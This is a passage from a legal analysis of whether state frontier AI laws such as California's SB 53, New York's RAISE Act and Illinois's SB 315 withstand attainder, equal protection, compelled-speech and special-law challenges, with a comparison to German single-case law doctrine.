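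In the appeal ruling, the judges gave Congress extra deference because it was deciding how to spend public money. A state that regulates private AI companies cannot claim the same deference, although *BellSouth* and the later security cases show that regulation can survive without it. The judges also defined punishment too narrowly to fit *Brown*. In *Nixon*, the Supreme Court explained that punishment can include disabling a "blameworthy or tainted" person to prevent future misconduct. The law in *Brown* barred Communists from union jobs because of what Congress thought they would do. A law meant to prevent future harm may therefore still be punitive if it rests on the legislature's judgment of someone's character.

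No court will resolve these points in the Planned Parenthood case. Planned Parenthood dropped its suit at the end of January 2026 and Talwani closed the case on 2 February, according to States Newsroom's *Planned Parenthood ends suit against Trump administration over serving Medicaid patients* (2026). The organisation withdrew without giving up its claims, so it can sue again. In a separate suit by a group of states, Talwani had blocked the section again on 2 December 2025, but the First Circuit put that order on hold six days later, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Planned Parenthood Defund*. The funding ban then ran out, and billing resumed on 5 July 2026. By then Planned Parenthood had closed nearly 30 of its roughly 600 clinics, citing the ban as a major reason. Congress had not renewed the ban by late November, when the campaign group Students for Life Action was still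 asking Republicans to pass a new one, according to Ertelt (2026), in *Pro-Life Group Urges Republicans to Defund Planned Parenthood Before Democrats Take Over*.

### SB 53 as enacted

An attainder claim against California's SB 53 would almost certainly fail, most clearly because the act's requirements are not punishment. The act requires large frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents. Legislatures did not historically use such duties to punish people, and ordinary businesses such as banks and drug makers have similar ones. The duties also plainly serve the stated purpose of informing the public and the state about catastrophic risk. The act's findings do not suggest a motive to punish, since they accuse no one of wrongdoing.

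The rule probably doesn't meet the specificity requirement either. Legislators could easily tell which firms they were about to bind, and no firm can undo having trained a frontier model, but the class is still open to new firms. Talwani objected that past receipts set the outer limit of the Planned Parenthood class, but SB 53 has no such limit.

A better argument for the firms would rely on *Brown*. They could argue that compute is a stand-in for danger, just as party membership was, and that nobody has proved in court that any particular developer is dangerous. But Warren's opinion also contains the answer, because he approved a banking law that kept people who worked for securities underwriters from serving in banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. That law relied on the temptations of a job, which anyone who held it would face. SB 53 similarly attaches duties to an activity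 and does not imply that the firms have bad intentions. It also leaves courts to decide whether a given firm is covered and has broken a duty.

### A threshold fixed to past facts

Suppose a state passed a law that applied to every company that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before 1 January 2026 and had earned more than $500 million in 2025. The class would be closed, and legislators could list every company in it on the day of the vote, so the law would count as specific on nearly every question that courts ask.

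If the law imposed the same duties as SB 53, it would still probably survive, because those duties are not a punishment, no matter which firms they apply to. The closest precedent is *SeaRiver*. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled some 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989, Congress barred from the sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since 22 March of that year. The date and quantity effectively singled out one ship. The appeals court upheld the ban because it did not punish the ship's owner, who could operate the tanker elsewhere. Congress also had a reason to keep ships with such a record out of the sound.

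Heavier burdens would make the answer uncertain. If the law barred the listed companies from training any new frontier model for five years, the ban would resemble the old exclusions from a trade, and the companies could do nothing to lift it. The state would have to explain why a newcomer could train an equally large model the next day. It might reply that the listed companies already had the most capable models, much as Congress singled out the Bell companies because of the networks they already owned. That reply would weaken as newcomers caught up.

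The law would be hardest for the state to defend if it followed an accident. If a company's model helped cause a disaster, and the legislature then found the company careless and barred it from recovering its losses or selling its products, the case would be like *Con Edison* in a different industry. The legislature could avoid most of the problem by dropping the dates, so that the rule applied to any developer that crossed the threshold or had a similar accident in future, and by letting a court decide fault.

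### A ban on a named Chinese firm

In February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would require federal agencies to remove the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their devices. The bill meets the specificity requirement for a bill of attainder because it names the company, and it would apply without a trial. An attainder claim would still fail because the ban would not count as punishment.

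In *Kaspersky*, an almost identical case, Congress stopped agencies from using one foreign company's software because it feared what a foreign government might do with it, and the company kept its private customers. DeepSeek could object that the bill leaves out other Chinese developers and gives it no way to win back its place on government devices. Neither objection helped Kaspersky, because the government is free to choose its suppliers and courts do not make Congress deal with every similar risk at once. DeepSeek might also have trouble bringing the claim, since the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, though an American subsidiary would be in a better position.

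A ban on all private use would be harder to defend. The TikTok judges relied heavily on the company's ability to return to the market after a sale, and a flat ban would offer no such option. Fear of data collection would also justify banning DeepSeek's app more easily than banning its downloaded model, because the company publishes the model's weights and anyone can run a copy on their own computer without sending data to China. Congress could still rely on other fears, such as hidden flaws in the model. The attainder clause does not require a close fit between a law and its purpose, only a purpose that a court can believe, and a court probably would believe it if Congress had evidence of such flaws.

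## Does singling out a few firms deny equal protection?

Companies usually lose attainder claims because they cannot show punishment. They do not need to show it to bring an equal protection claim. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". The Supreme Court has treated corporations as persons for this purpose since the 1880s, and it holds Congress to the same standard through the Fifth Amendment. A firm can therefore challenge any law that treats it worse than a similar firm.

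Most equal protection challenges to these laws fail too. Nearly every statute treats some people worse than others, and judges would second-guess most of what legislatures do if they examined each distinction closely. Courts therefore reserve heightened scrutiny for a few kinds of law. A law that classifies people by race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that classifies people by sex faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. Rules that sort businesses by size, revenue or product ordinarily get rational basis review, under which a classification stands if any legitimate purpose could conceivably support it.

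### From American Express to hot dog carts

The Supreme Court was briefly stricter about economic rules. Illinois required firms that sold money orders to get a licence, but its statute exempted American Express by name. A small partnership sued because the act would have stopped it from selling its own money orders through drugstores and grocery shops. In *Morey v. Doud* (1957) the majority accepted that American Express was large and solvent, but objected that the exemption would continue even if the company's finances collapsed, while a rival that became just as sound could never get one. The majority called this a "closed class" and ruled for the partnership.

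*Morey* lasted 19 years. In 1972 New Orleans banned food carts from the French Quarter, except for vendors who had worked there for at least eight years. Two businesses qualified, one selling hot dogs and the other ice cream. Nancy Dukes, who had sold hot dogs in the Quarter for only two years, won in the appeals court, which relied on *Morey*. The Supreme Court reversed in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976) and overruled *Morey*, describing it as the only case in half a century in which it had struck down a purely economic regulation on equal protection grounds alone. The justices wrote that the city could reasonably phase out the carts, and that it could think the older vendors had come to depend on the trade or had become part of the district's charm.

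The eight-year rule upheld in *Dukes* closed the class of exempt vendors as firmly as a list of names would have, so federal equal protection law does not treat a closed class as a defect in itself. A state could probably impose SB 53's duties only on developers that had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026, provided a judge could imagine a sensible reason for the date. The bans on special laws in many state constitutions can be stricter.

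In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court explained how little a government has to prove. Congress had required cable television systems to get a franchise from local government but exempted some that served apartment buildings. A company could use one satellite dish to serve several neighbouring buildings without a franchise only if the buildings had the same owner. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that Congress might have thought that systems serving buildings with one owner were usually too small to be worth regulating, or that a company with a dish on one building could cheaply add the neighbours and gain a local monopoly. It did not matter whether anyone in Congress had thought of either reason.

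Under *Beach*, a legislature does not have to state its reasons, and its choices may rest on "rational speculation" without evidence. The challenger has to disprove every conceivable justification. Thomas added that judges should be especially deferential when a law has to draw a line, because some people with nearly as good a claim will always end up on the wrong side.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought this test amounted to almost no review. He was nearly right, though challengers occasionally win, especially when an economic classification contradicts its own justification. California once required a licence from people who kept mice, rats and pigeons out of buildings without using pesticides, but not from people who did the same with bats, raccoons and squirrels. The state defended the licence as protection against pesticides that workers might come across on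 the job. In *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down the distinction because the exempt workers were more likely to come across pesticides.

### A class of one

Equal protection also protects individuals. Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a right to use a strip of her land, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. Olech believed that officials were taking revenge for a lawsuit she and her husband had won against the village. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". A person can bring such a claim if the government intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Justice Stephen Breyer would also have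 required ill will, to keep ordinary zoning disputes from becoming constitutional cases.

A class-of-one claim rarely helps a company that a legislature has singled out. The rational basis test still applies, and the company also has to find another firm that is like it in every respect that matters, as the Ninth Circuit required in *SmileDirectClub v. Tippins* (2022). A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue might point to one with $400 million, but the state would answer that revenue distinguishes them.

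Officials who choose firms one by one are more exposed to equal protection claims than legislatures are. If an agency could designate any developer as dangerous, and it designated one but ignored a rival with the same models and safety record, the first developer could point to the rival as a similar firm that was treated differently. Breyer's concern about ill will also applies more readily to officials, as in the 2025 executive orders against named law firms, because one person's motive explains that person's decision more easily than it explains a whole legislature's vote.

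### Hostility to a group

The Supreme Court has ruled against some laws that rested on hostility to a group, even under rational basis review. In 1971 Congress denied food stamps to any household whose members were not all related. The legislative record was thin, but it showed that some legislators wanted to keep "hippies" and "hippie communes" out of the programme. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the Court struck down the rule, holding that a bare desire to harm a politically unpopular group is not a legitimate government interest. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), it ruled against a Texas city that had refused a permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, because the city's reasons other than hostility applied equally to buildings it allowed, such as hospitals and fraternity houses.

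Under these cases, a hostile remark alone is not enough to invalidate a law. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), a challenge to limits on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, the Court said it had struck down laws on this ground only when it could find no purpose for them apart from the desire to harm, so a challenger must also show that the law has no other purpose. The successful challengers have been groups of people, such as the unrelated households in *Moreno*, and the Supreme Court has never used this reasoning to protect a large company. Walmart and Uber have each come close to testing whether it could.

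### Maryland and Walmart

In January 2006 Maryland passed the Fair Share Health Care Fund Act. It applied to private employers with at least 10,000 workers in the state. If a for-profit employer spent less than 8% of its payroll on health insurance, it had to pay the difference to the state, which would use the money for Medicaid.

Four employers were large enough to be covered, but only Walmart was likely to pay, according to the federal trial court's opinion in *Retail Industry Leaders Ass'n v. Fielder* (Motz, 2006). Johns Hopkins University met a lower 6% standard for non-profits. The defence company Northrop Grumman met the 8% standard because it had successfully lobbied for a clause that let employers leave out pay above the state's median household income. The supermarket chain Giant Food, which had lobbied for the act, already spent well over 8%. Walmart said it had never reached 8%.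 Judge J. Frederick Motz found that legislators expected the spending rule to affect Walmart alone, and when he considered whether the payment was a tax, he remarked that a class of one "could not be narrower".

A retail trade association sued on Walmart's behalf, arguing mainly that the act conflicted with ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and that it denied equal protection because it targeted one company. Motz struck the act down under ERISA but ruled against the association on equal protection, The Washington Times (2006) reported. The following year the federal appeals court affirmed his judgment by two votes to one. Judge Paul Niemeyer wrote for the majority that the spending provision "was crafted to cover just Wal-Mart", which had about 16,000 workers in Maryland, and linked it to a national campaign to make the company spend more on health insurance.

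The evidence of targeting in *Fielder* was about as strong as such evidence gets, but it did not sustain an equal protection claim. A legislature could reasonably think that a very large employer with a thin health plan leaves many workers to rely on Medicaid, so the 10,000-worker line makes some sense. The clause written for Northrop Grumman is harder to defend, but under *Beach* a judge needs only a conceivable reason for it, such as a wish to measure how well employers insure their lower-paid workers. Walmart escaped the law because of a federal statute on benefit plans, and frontier AI developers currently have no comparable statute to rely on.

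### California and Uber

California's AB 5, passed in 2019, addressed companies that avoid paying for benefits such as sick leave and unemployment insurance by wrongly treating their employees as independent contractors. The act adopted the "ABC test", which counts a worker as an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade of the same kind. The act exempted many occupations, leaving them under an older and more flexible test. It did the same for referral agencies, which connect customers with people who provide a service, if they met certain conditions. In 2020 the legislature amended the act so that delivery and transport companies could not use the referral agency exemption.

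Uber, the delivery company Postmates and two drivers argued that the law denied them equal protection because Wag!, an app for hiring dog walkers, could qualify for the flexible test and Uber could not, even though both companies ran apps that connected customers with workers.

The companies won their first appeal in March 2023, when three Ninth Circuit judges held that their claim was plausible because lawmakers had been openly hostile to them, according to *Ninth Circuit's Recalibration of Equal Protection Favors Businesses*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The judges thought the main reason for AB 5 was that its author, Assemblywoman Lorena Gonzalez, disliked Uber, Postmates and similar businesses.

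Eleven judges of the same court reheard the case and reached the opposite result in June 2024. In *Olson v. State of California*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2024) wrote that the companies had to rule out every conceivable justification for the law and had failed to do so. The legislature saw transport and delivery companies as the worst offenders, and that was a plausible reason to treat them differently from dog-walking apps. AB 5 was not irrational even if it left out other industries with the same problem. The court also left in place the earlier panel's rejection of an attainder claim.

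Nguyen's reasoning makes it very hard for a company to win by proving that lawmakers disliked it. Lawmakers often dislike a company because of what they think it has done, and that belief then supplies the rational basis. In *Olson*, the sponsor's hostility and the legislature's reason for acting were largely the same. The reasoning arguably leaves little protection against a legislature that invents a grievance, though the attainder clause still covers the worst cases, in which lawmakers declare a company guilty and punish it.

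Uber also had a political remedy. In 2020 it joined other app companies in a campaign that cost more than $200 million for Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors under certain conditions, and California's voters approved it. That result supports the view that large companies need less help from judges than small, unpopular groups do.

### The state AI laws under the lenient test

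SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would almost certainly survive rational basis review. Compute is a plausible sign of which models are most capable. A legislature could set the $500 million line because bigger firms can better afford compliance staff, because their products reach more people, or because a small state office can supervise only a few companies. New York and Illinois adopted no findings to explain the line, but *Beach* does not require any.

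Leaving out smaller developers is not an equal protection problem either. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may address a problem one step at a time, starting with the part that seems most urgent. The AI laws also look much less targeted than Maryland's health spending act, which the state's General Assembly expected to make one company pay and whose formula it changed to protect another. California raised its revenue threshold after opposition to the bill, but any firm that grows past it can still come under the law.

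New York's exemptions are a little harder to defend. The exemption for the Empire AI research consortium resembles the one for American Express in *Morey*, but *Morey* is no longer good law, and a legislature can easily explain why it spares academic research. New York also exempts colleges and universities in the state. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985), a rare win for a business, the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not justify taxing out-of-state insurers more heavily by its wish to promote its own insurers. An out-of-state university that trained a frontier model might make a similar argument against New York, although no university is known to have spent close to enough on compute to be covered.

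### When a law burdens a few speakers

Courts review a law much more strictly when it burdens the speech of the firms it regulates. Most of these cases arise under the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press, but judges often discuss them in terms of equal treatment.

In 1971 Minnesota began taxing the paper and ink that publishers used. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year, which left only 11 publishers owing tax that year. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, and one of them, the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company, paid roughly two-thirds of the tax. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the tax down. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found no evidence that the state had meant to punish anyone. She reasoned that a government that can tax a few newspapers separately can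 threaten them, and that the exemption made the tax resemble "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers".

*Minneapolis Star* is the most useful precedent for a frontier developer. Minnesota's threshold was neutral and numerical, it could cover new firms, and the state said it wanted to help smaller ones. Those points would have been a good defence under rational basis review, but the state needed a much better reason because the tax fell on the press.

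Four years later, in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Court ruled for a general-interest magazine that had to pay sales tax while religious, professional, trade and sports journals were exempt. Only a few Arkansas magazines owed the tax, but the greater problem was that officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was exempt. The Court does allow some unequal burdens on speakers. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), it let Arkansas tax cable television but not newspapers and magazines, because the tax reached about a hundred cable systems and did not depend on what they showed.

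The Court drew the limits most clearly in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). Congress had required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and the operators argued that this singled them out. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that heightened scrutiny is unnecessary when some special characteristic of the regulated medium justifies treating it differently. A cable company controlled the only wire into most of its customers' homes and could cut off a broadcaster. The requirement also applied to almost every cable system in the country, so it posed less risk of retaliation than Minnesota's tax. Because the requirement still interfered with the operators' speech, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, and it upheld the requirement in 1997.

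The Court used the same idea in January 2025 to uphold the law that names TikTok. TikTok argued that Congress had singled it out from other speakers. The justices found that the Chinese government's potential control over the app, together with the data the app collects from Americans, was a special characteristic that justified different treatment. They applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Naming a company in a statute therefore does not automatically trigger strict scrutiny, even if the company runs a platform for speech.

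### Size thresholds in social media laws

In 2022, two appeals courts considered size thresholds for technology companies. Florida had limited how social media platforms with more than $100 million in yearly revenue or at least 100 million monthly users could remove or demote posts. It first exempted any company that owned a theme park in the state, which helped Disney, but repealed the exemption in April 2022 after a political dispute with Disney. Texas passed a similar law for platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States.

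NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued in both cases that the thresholds discriminated among speakers and called for strict scrutiny. Neither court accepted this, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's limits on content moderation because they interfered with the platforms' editorial choices, but held that the focus on large platforms did not by itself subject the whole act to strict scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law. It reasoned, much as the Supreme Court had in *Turner*, that the largest platforms had market power that smaller ones lacked.

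Both rulings have lost their force as precedent. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set them aside because neither court had considered everything the laws covered. It did not decide whether a size threshold needs special justification, but it rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that platforms express nothing when they choose which posts to show. The appeals judges' reasoning about size can still persuade another court, and it favours the states. Under that reasoning, a threshold is safer if size is related to the problem the law addresses. This was easy to argue for social media because market power grows with the number of users. For frontier AI, the equivalent argument is strong for compute thresholds and weak for revenue thresholds.

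### Are safety frameworks protected speech?

An AI developer that wants heightened scrutiny must first show that the law regulates its speech. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued in Colorado that building a model is an expressive act. No appeals court has decided whether that is right. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output counts as speech. Developers do not need to win that argument against SB 53, because the act makes them write and publish documents, and the First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

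How strictly a court reviews compelled disclosures depends on what the company has to disclose. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Supreme Court also said in *Zauderer* that a state may deal with problems piecemeal, which would largely defeat a complaint that a disclosure rule covers too few firms. Courts are stricter when a company has to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make large social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism.

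The closest guide is a November 2026 Ninth Circuit decision on two California climate laws, which matters because the court had to decide which kinds of report a state can demand. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million, the same figure as in SB 53, to publish reports every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), so it would be hard to argue that either law singles out a handful of speakers.

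On 9 November the court let California collect figures on a company's own emissions and on those from the energy it buys, treating the figures as commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. It ruled against the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which a company often has to estimate, and against all of SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges saw risk reports as predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. They applied strict scrutiny and thought California could have used milder means, such as encouraging voluntary reporting. The ruling is preliminary. The trial court must still decide the merits and whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers and customers.

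Two of the judges, Nguyen and Mark Bennett, had also heard *Olson*. They deferred to California almost completely when it chose which companies to burden, but much less when it required companies to publish their views about risk.

Much of the information SB 53 requires resembles the emissions figures. Each new model's transparency report must give facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Incident reports describe past events and go to a state office instead of the public. A challenge to these duties would probably fail.

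The safety frameworks and risk summaries that large frontier developers must publish are closer to the disclosures SB 261 requires. They contain predictions about uncertain events, and people disagree about how serious the dangers are. A developer could argue that California is making it take part in a public debate on the state's terms.

California could answer that the documents concern the company's own product, while SB 261 asked companies to speculate about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation. It could add that no state tells a developer what to conclude, that whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is at least partly a technical question, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. The court's preference for voluntary reporting may be the hardest point for the state, because several leading developers published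 safety frameworks before any law required them. The state can reply that a company can abandon a voluntary framework whenever it becomes inconvenient.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, the small number of covered firms would matter. Challengers could argue that a state with a truly compelling interest would not exempt a company with $400 million in annual revenue and an equally capable model, and they could quote SB 53's own finding that smaller companies may pose significant risks in future. California could rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), where the Supreme Court said that a state need not address every part of a problem at once, even when it regulates speech. A law that covers few firms also compels less speech. Still, the state would have to support the $500 million threshold with evidence.

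The factual duties look safe, but the published risk assessments look open to challenge, particularly in the Ninth Circuit. Federal judges in New York and Illinois, which are in other circuits, do not have to follow the climate ruling.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

No developer is known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of early December 2026. The lawsuits so far concern broader AI laws, and xAI has brought the most prominent ones.

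The Colorado suit includes an equal protection claim that is easy to misread as an objection to singling out firms. Colorado's law would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued before the law took effect and made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. It argued that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) to suit the state's views. The Justice Department then asked to join the case on xAI's side. It alleged that the law denied equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase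 diversity.

The department's claim is about how the law treats people affected by AI systems. It does not argue that a state must regulate small developers along with large ones, an argument that would not have suited Colorado's law, which applied to developers according to what their systems were used for. The case therefore offers little help to a company that objects to the thresholds in SB 53. Colorado had also repealed the regulations by July 2026 (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), and a repeal normally leaves a court with nothing to decide.

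xAI has also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The Justice Department backed the company there too, and in August a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. That ban does not depend on a company's size either.

A second California case poses more of a threat to the frontier laws. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used for training, whatever their size. xAI argues that this takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block the law for now, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California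 AI Transparency Ruling 2026*. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Some legal experts worry that the appeal could undo AI transparency laws in general, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The worry is reasonable if the judges write broadly about compelled speech, but the climate ruling makes that less likely. A summary of training data describes what a company has already done, much like an emissions report. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for stronger speech protections, supports disclosure here. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that large technology companies control information the public needs about how generative AI works.

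If xAI wins on narrow grounds, such as trade secrets, SB 53 will be less vulnerable, because it lets developers redact trade secrets. A win on compelled speech would give every large frontier developer an argument against having to publish its framework. New York's filing duties begin on 1 January 2027, so a company that wants to challenge the RAISE Act has a practical reason to sue soon.

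## Do any constitutions require general laws outright?

Most state constitutions restrict special laws, in reaction to the favouritism of nineteenth-century legislatures. California, New York and Illinois each have such a clause, though the wording differs considerably. These clauses bind only the state's own legislature, not Congress. An AI developer with no case against a state law under the federal Constitution may therefore still have one under the state's constitution.

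### The clauses in California, New York and Illinois

California's clause sounds the strictest. Article IV, section 16 bars a special law if a general one "can be made applicable", according to Justia's *California Constitution*. Read literally, the clause would forbid almost every special law, because a drafter can nearly always turn a special rule into a general one. Courts instead ask whether the legislature had a reasonable basis for the class it chose.

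In December 1963 the Baldwin Hills dam in Los Angeles burst and flooded the houses below it. The legislature passed an act for that one disaster because, it said, the victims urgently needed money to repair their homes. A state appeal court refused to call the act's classification "palpably arbitrary". The judges said in their opinion (published on Justia) that courts decide whether a general law would have worked, but should not ignore the legislature's reasons for passing a special one.

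A later case involved an even smaller class, the sole sponsor of the Law School Admission Test. In 2012 California barred the sponsor from telling law schools which applicants had received extra time because of a disability. The sponsor argued that the law denied it equal protection and was an invalid special statute. It won a preliminary injunction, but an appeal court lifted the injunction in *Law School Admission Council v. State of California* (2014). SB 53 is easier to defend than either of these laws, since it covers any developer that meets its definition and includes a finding that explains its narrow scope.

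New York's constitution bans private or local bills only on the subjects listed in Article III, section 17 (New York State Senate, *Cases in which private or local bills shall not be passed*). These include changing people's names, moving county seats and regulating interest rates. The list also covers bills that give a private corporation an exclusive privilege or immunity, and bills that exempt a person or firm from property tax.

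The leading case on that last item is the New York Court of Appeals' *Hotel Dorset Co. v. Trust for Cultural Resources* (1978). In 1976 the legislature created a scheme to support struggling museums by giving tax benefits to those that developed their land. Only the Museum of Modern Art, which wanted to build an apartment tower, met the conditions. The trial judge upheld the scheme because its wording "opens similar opportunities in the future to others" (quoted on Midpage). The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, also upheld it.

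The RAISE Act is safer still, because safety duties for AI developers are not on New York's list of forbidden subjects. Its exemption for the Empire AI consortium comes closest to one, since a rival consortium might call it an immunity granted by name. That claim would be weak, because the act also exempts universities and Empire AI's immunity is therefore not exclusive. A court that disagreed could remove the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

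The Illinois constitution has the clause that matters most for frontier AI laws. Article IV, section 13 forbids a special law "when a general law is or can be made applicable" and requires judges to decide when that is so (Counsel Stack, *Illinois Constitution*). They have used this power often.

A 1995 Illinois act limited compensation for pain, suffering and similar losses to $500,000 per person. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the limit was a special law because it favoured some wrongdoers over others without a good reason. A company that injured someone slightly had to pay in full, while one that maimed someone could pay only a fraction of the losses. The legislature wanted to make awards more consistent and reduce litigation costs, but the court did not believe the limit would do either. It struck down large parts of the act, as Casemine's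 *Constitutional Invalidity of Illinois Civil Justice Reform Act 1995* describes.

*Best* officially applied the same rational basis test that governs equal protection, but the court examined the legislature's explanation instead of supplying a better one. This difference could matter to an AI developer because federal law lets a state's lawyers defend a threshold with any conceivable reason, whereas in Illinois they should expect the court to examine the reason they give.

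### Small classes that can grow

Illinois courts have been strictest with laws that cover a fixed group no one can later join. One act changed the labour rules for police officers employed by school districts, but only in districts that had their own police department when the act took effect, which in practice meant Peoria. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2013 that the act was special legislation, because a district that set up a police department later would face the same labour problems under different rules.

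The court reached a similar result in 2016 in a case about an airport near Moline. The legislature had exempted land there from property tax so that Elliott Aviation, the only company of its kind leasing from the airport authority, would expand in Illinois rather than Iowa. The local school district stood to lose more than $150,000 a year, according to Hall Approved's *Moline School District v. Quinn*. The exemption could have covered a second company at the same airport, but the court saw no reason to treat that airport differently from others in Illinois, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary. Even a class that other companies can join must therefore be defined in a way that fits the law's purpose.

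SB 315 should pass both parts of this test, since its class is open and compute is a plausible sign of danger. The $500 million revenue threshold is more vulnerable, because a challenger could compare it to the limit in *Best*.

In 2006 the Illinois legislature imposed a surcharge on casinos with more than $200 million in receipts to help the state's racetracks. The state argued that larger casinos could more easily absorb the cost. The trial court rejected that argument, according to Quimbee's *Empress Casino Joliet Corp. v. Giannoulias*, but the state's Supreme Court reversed in 2008 and upheld the surcharge. The case mostly concerned a clause on uniform taxation, so it does not settle the special-law question, but it shows that Illinois judges accept ability to pay as a reason for a revenue threshold.

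A law that covered only developers that had passed 10^26 FLOP before 2026 would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. It would probably survive a federal equal protection challenge under *New Orleans v. Dukes*, but the Peoria decision would be a serious obstacle in Illinois.

### Germany's ban on single-case laws

Germany comes closer to an outright requirement. Article 19(1) of the Basic Law, the country's constitution, says that a law restricting a basic right must apply generally and not only to a single case. This requirement covers only acts of parliament, not regulations issued by ministers, and it does not apply to laws that restrict no basic right.

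*Einzelfallgesetze* (2009), a note by the German Bundestag's research service, explains that a law is general if its abstract wording makes it impossible to foresee exactly how many cases it will cover and which ones. A law can meet this test even if legislators had a particular firm in mind or only one case exists so far.

In 1961, Germany's Constitutional Court held that a law can be general even if it covers only one business when parliament considers it. A law on shop opening hours contained a rule for pharmacies in railway stations. When a parliamentary committee discussed the rule, the only such pharmacy was in Frankfurt, and members mentioned it specifically. They also knew of plans for another in Nuremberg. The Frankfurt owner complained that parliament had written a law about one shop. The court rejected this argument because the rule would apply to every station pharmacy that opened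 later, and legislators had good reason to expect more. It found that they had not chosen general words merely to disguise a single-case law.

Frontier AI laws resemble the pharmacy rule. Legislators could identify most of the firms the laws would bind, but they also expected more developers to train models large enough to be covered.

The 1969 *Rheinstahl* decision concerned an amendment that critics called a "Lex Rheinstahl", a law made for one company. German law gives workers in coal and steel companies an unusually strong say on supervisory boards, and a group could leave this system once coal and steel became a small enough part of its business. Parliament changed the law to delay such exits while Rheinstahl, an industrial group, was close to leaving.

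The court held that laws responding to a specific situation are neither forbidden nor reviewed more strictly than other laws. Apart from article 19(1), the Basic Law does not require laws to be general. The judges added that regulating a single case may even be necessary, especially in economic and social policy. This is almost the opposite of Hayek's view that laws should not single anyone out. The court refined its position in 1992, when it said that parliament may not pick one case from a series of similar ones, but may regulate a unique case if it has objective reasons.

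As of March 2009, the Constitutional Court had never annulled a law for breaching article 19(1). Companies have had more success under the general guarantee of equality. In 1999 the court considered another version of the coal and steel rules, which applied to a corporate group if its coal and steel subsidiaries had more than 2,000 workers. The judges accepted that the rule was general enough for article 19(1) but held that the headcount test violated equality. In a very large group, 2,000 workers might be a tiny part of the business, so the headcount was a poor guide to whether the group still belonged to the coal and steel industry. The judges accepted an alternative test that measured the industry's share of the group's output. The $500 million threshold in the American AI laws has a similar weakness, because it counts a firm's revenue from all its businesses.

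### Amazon and Germany's competition act

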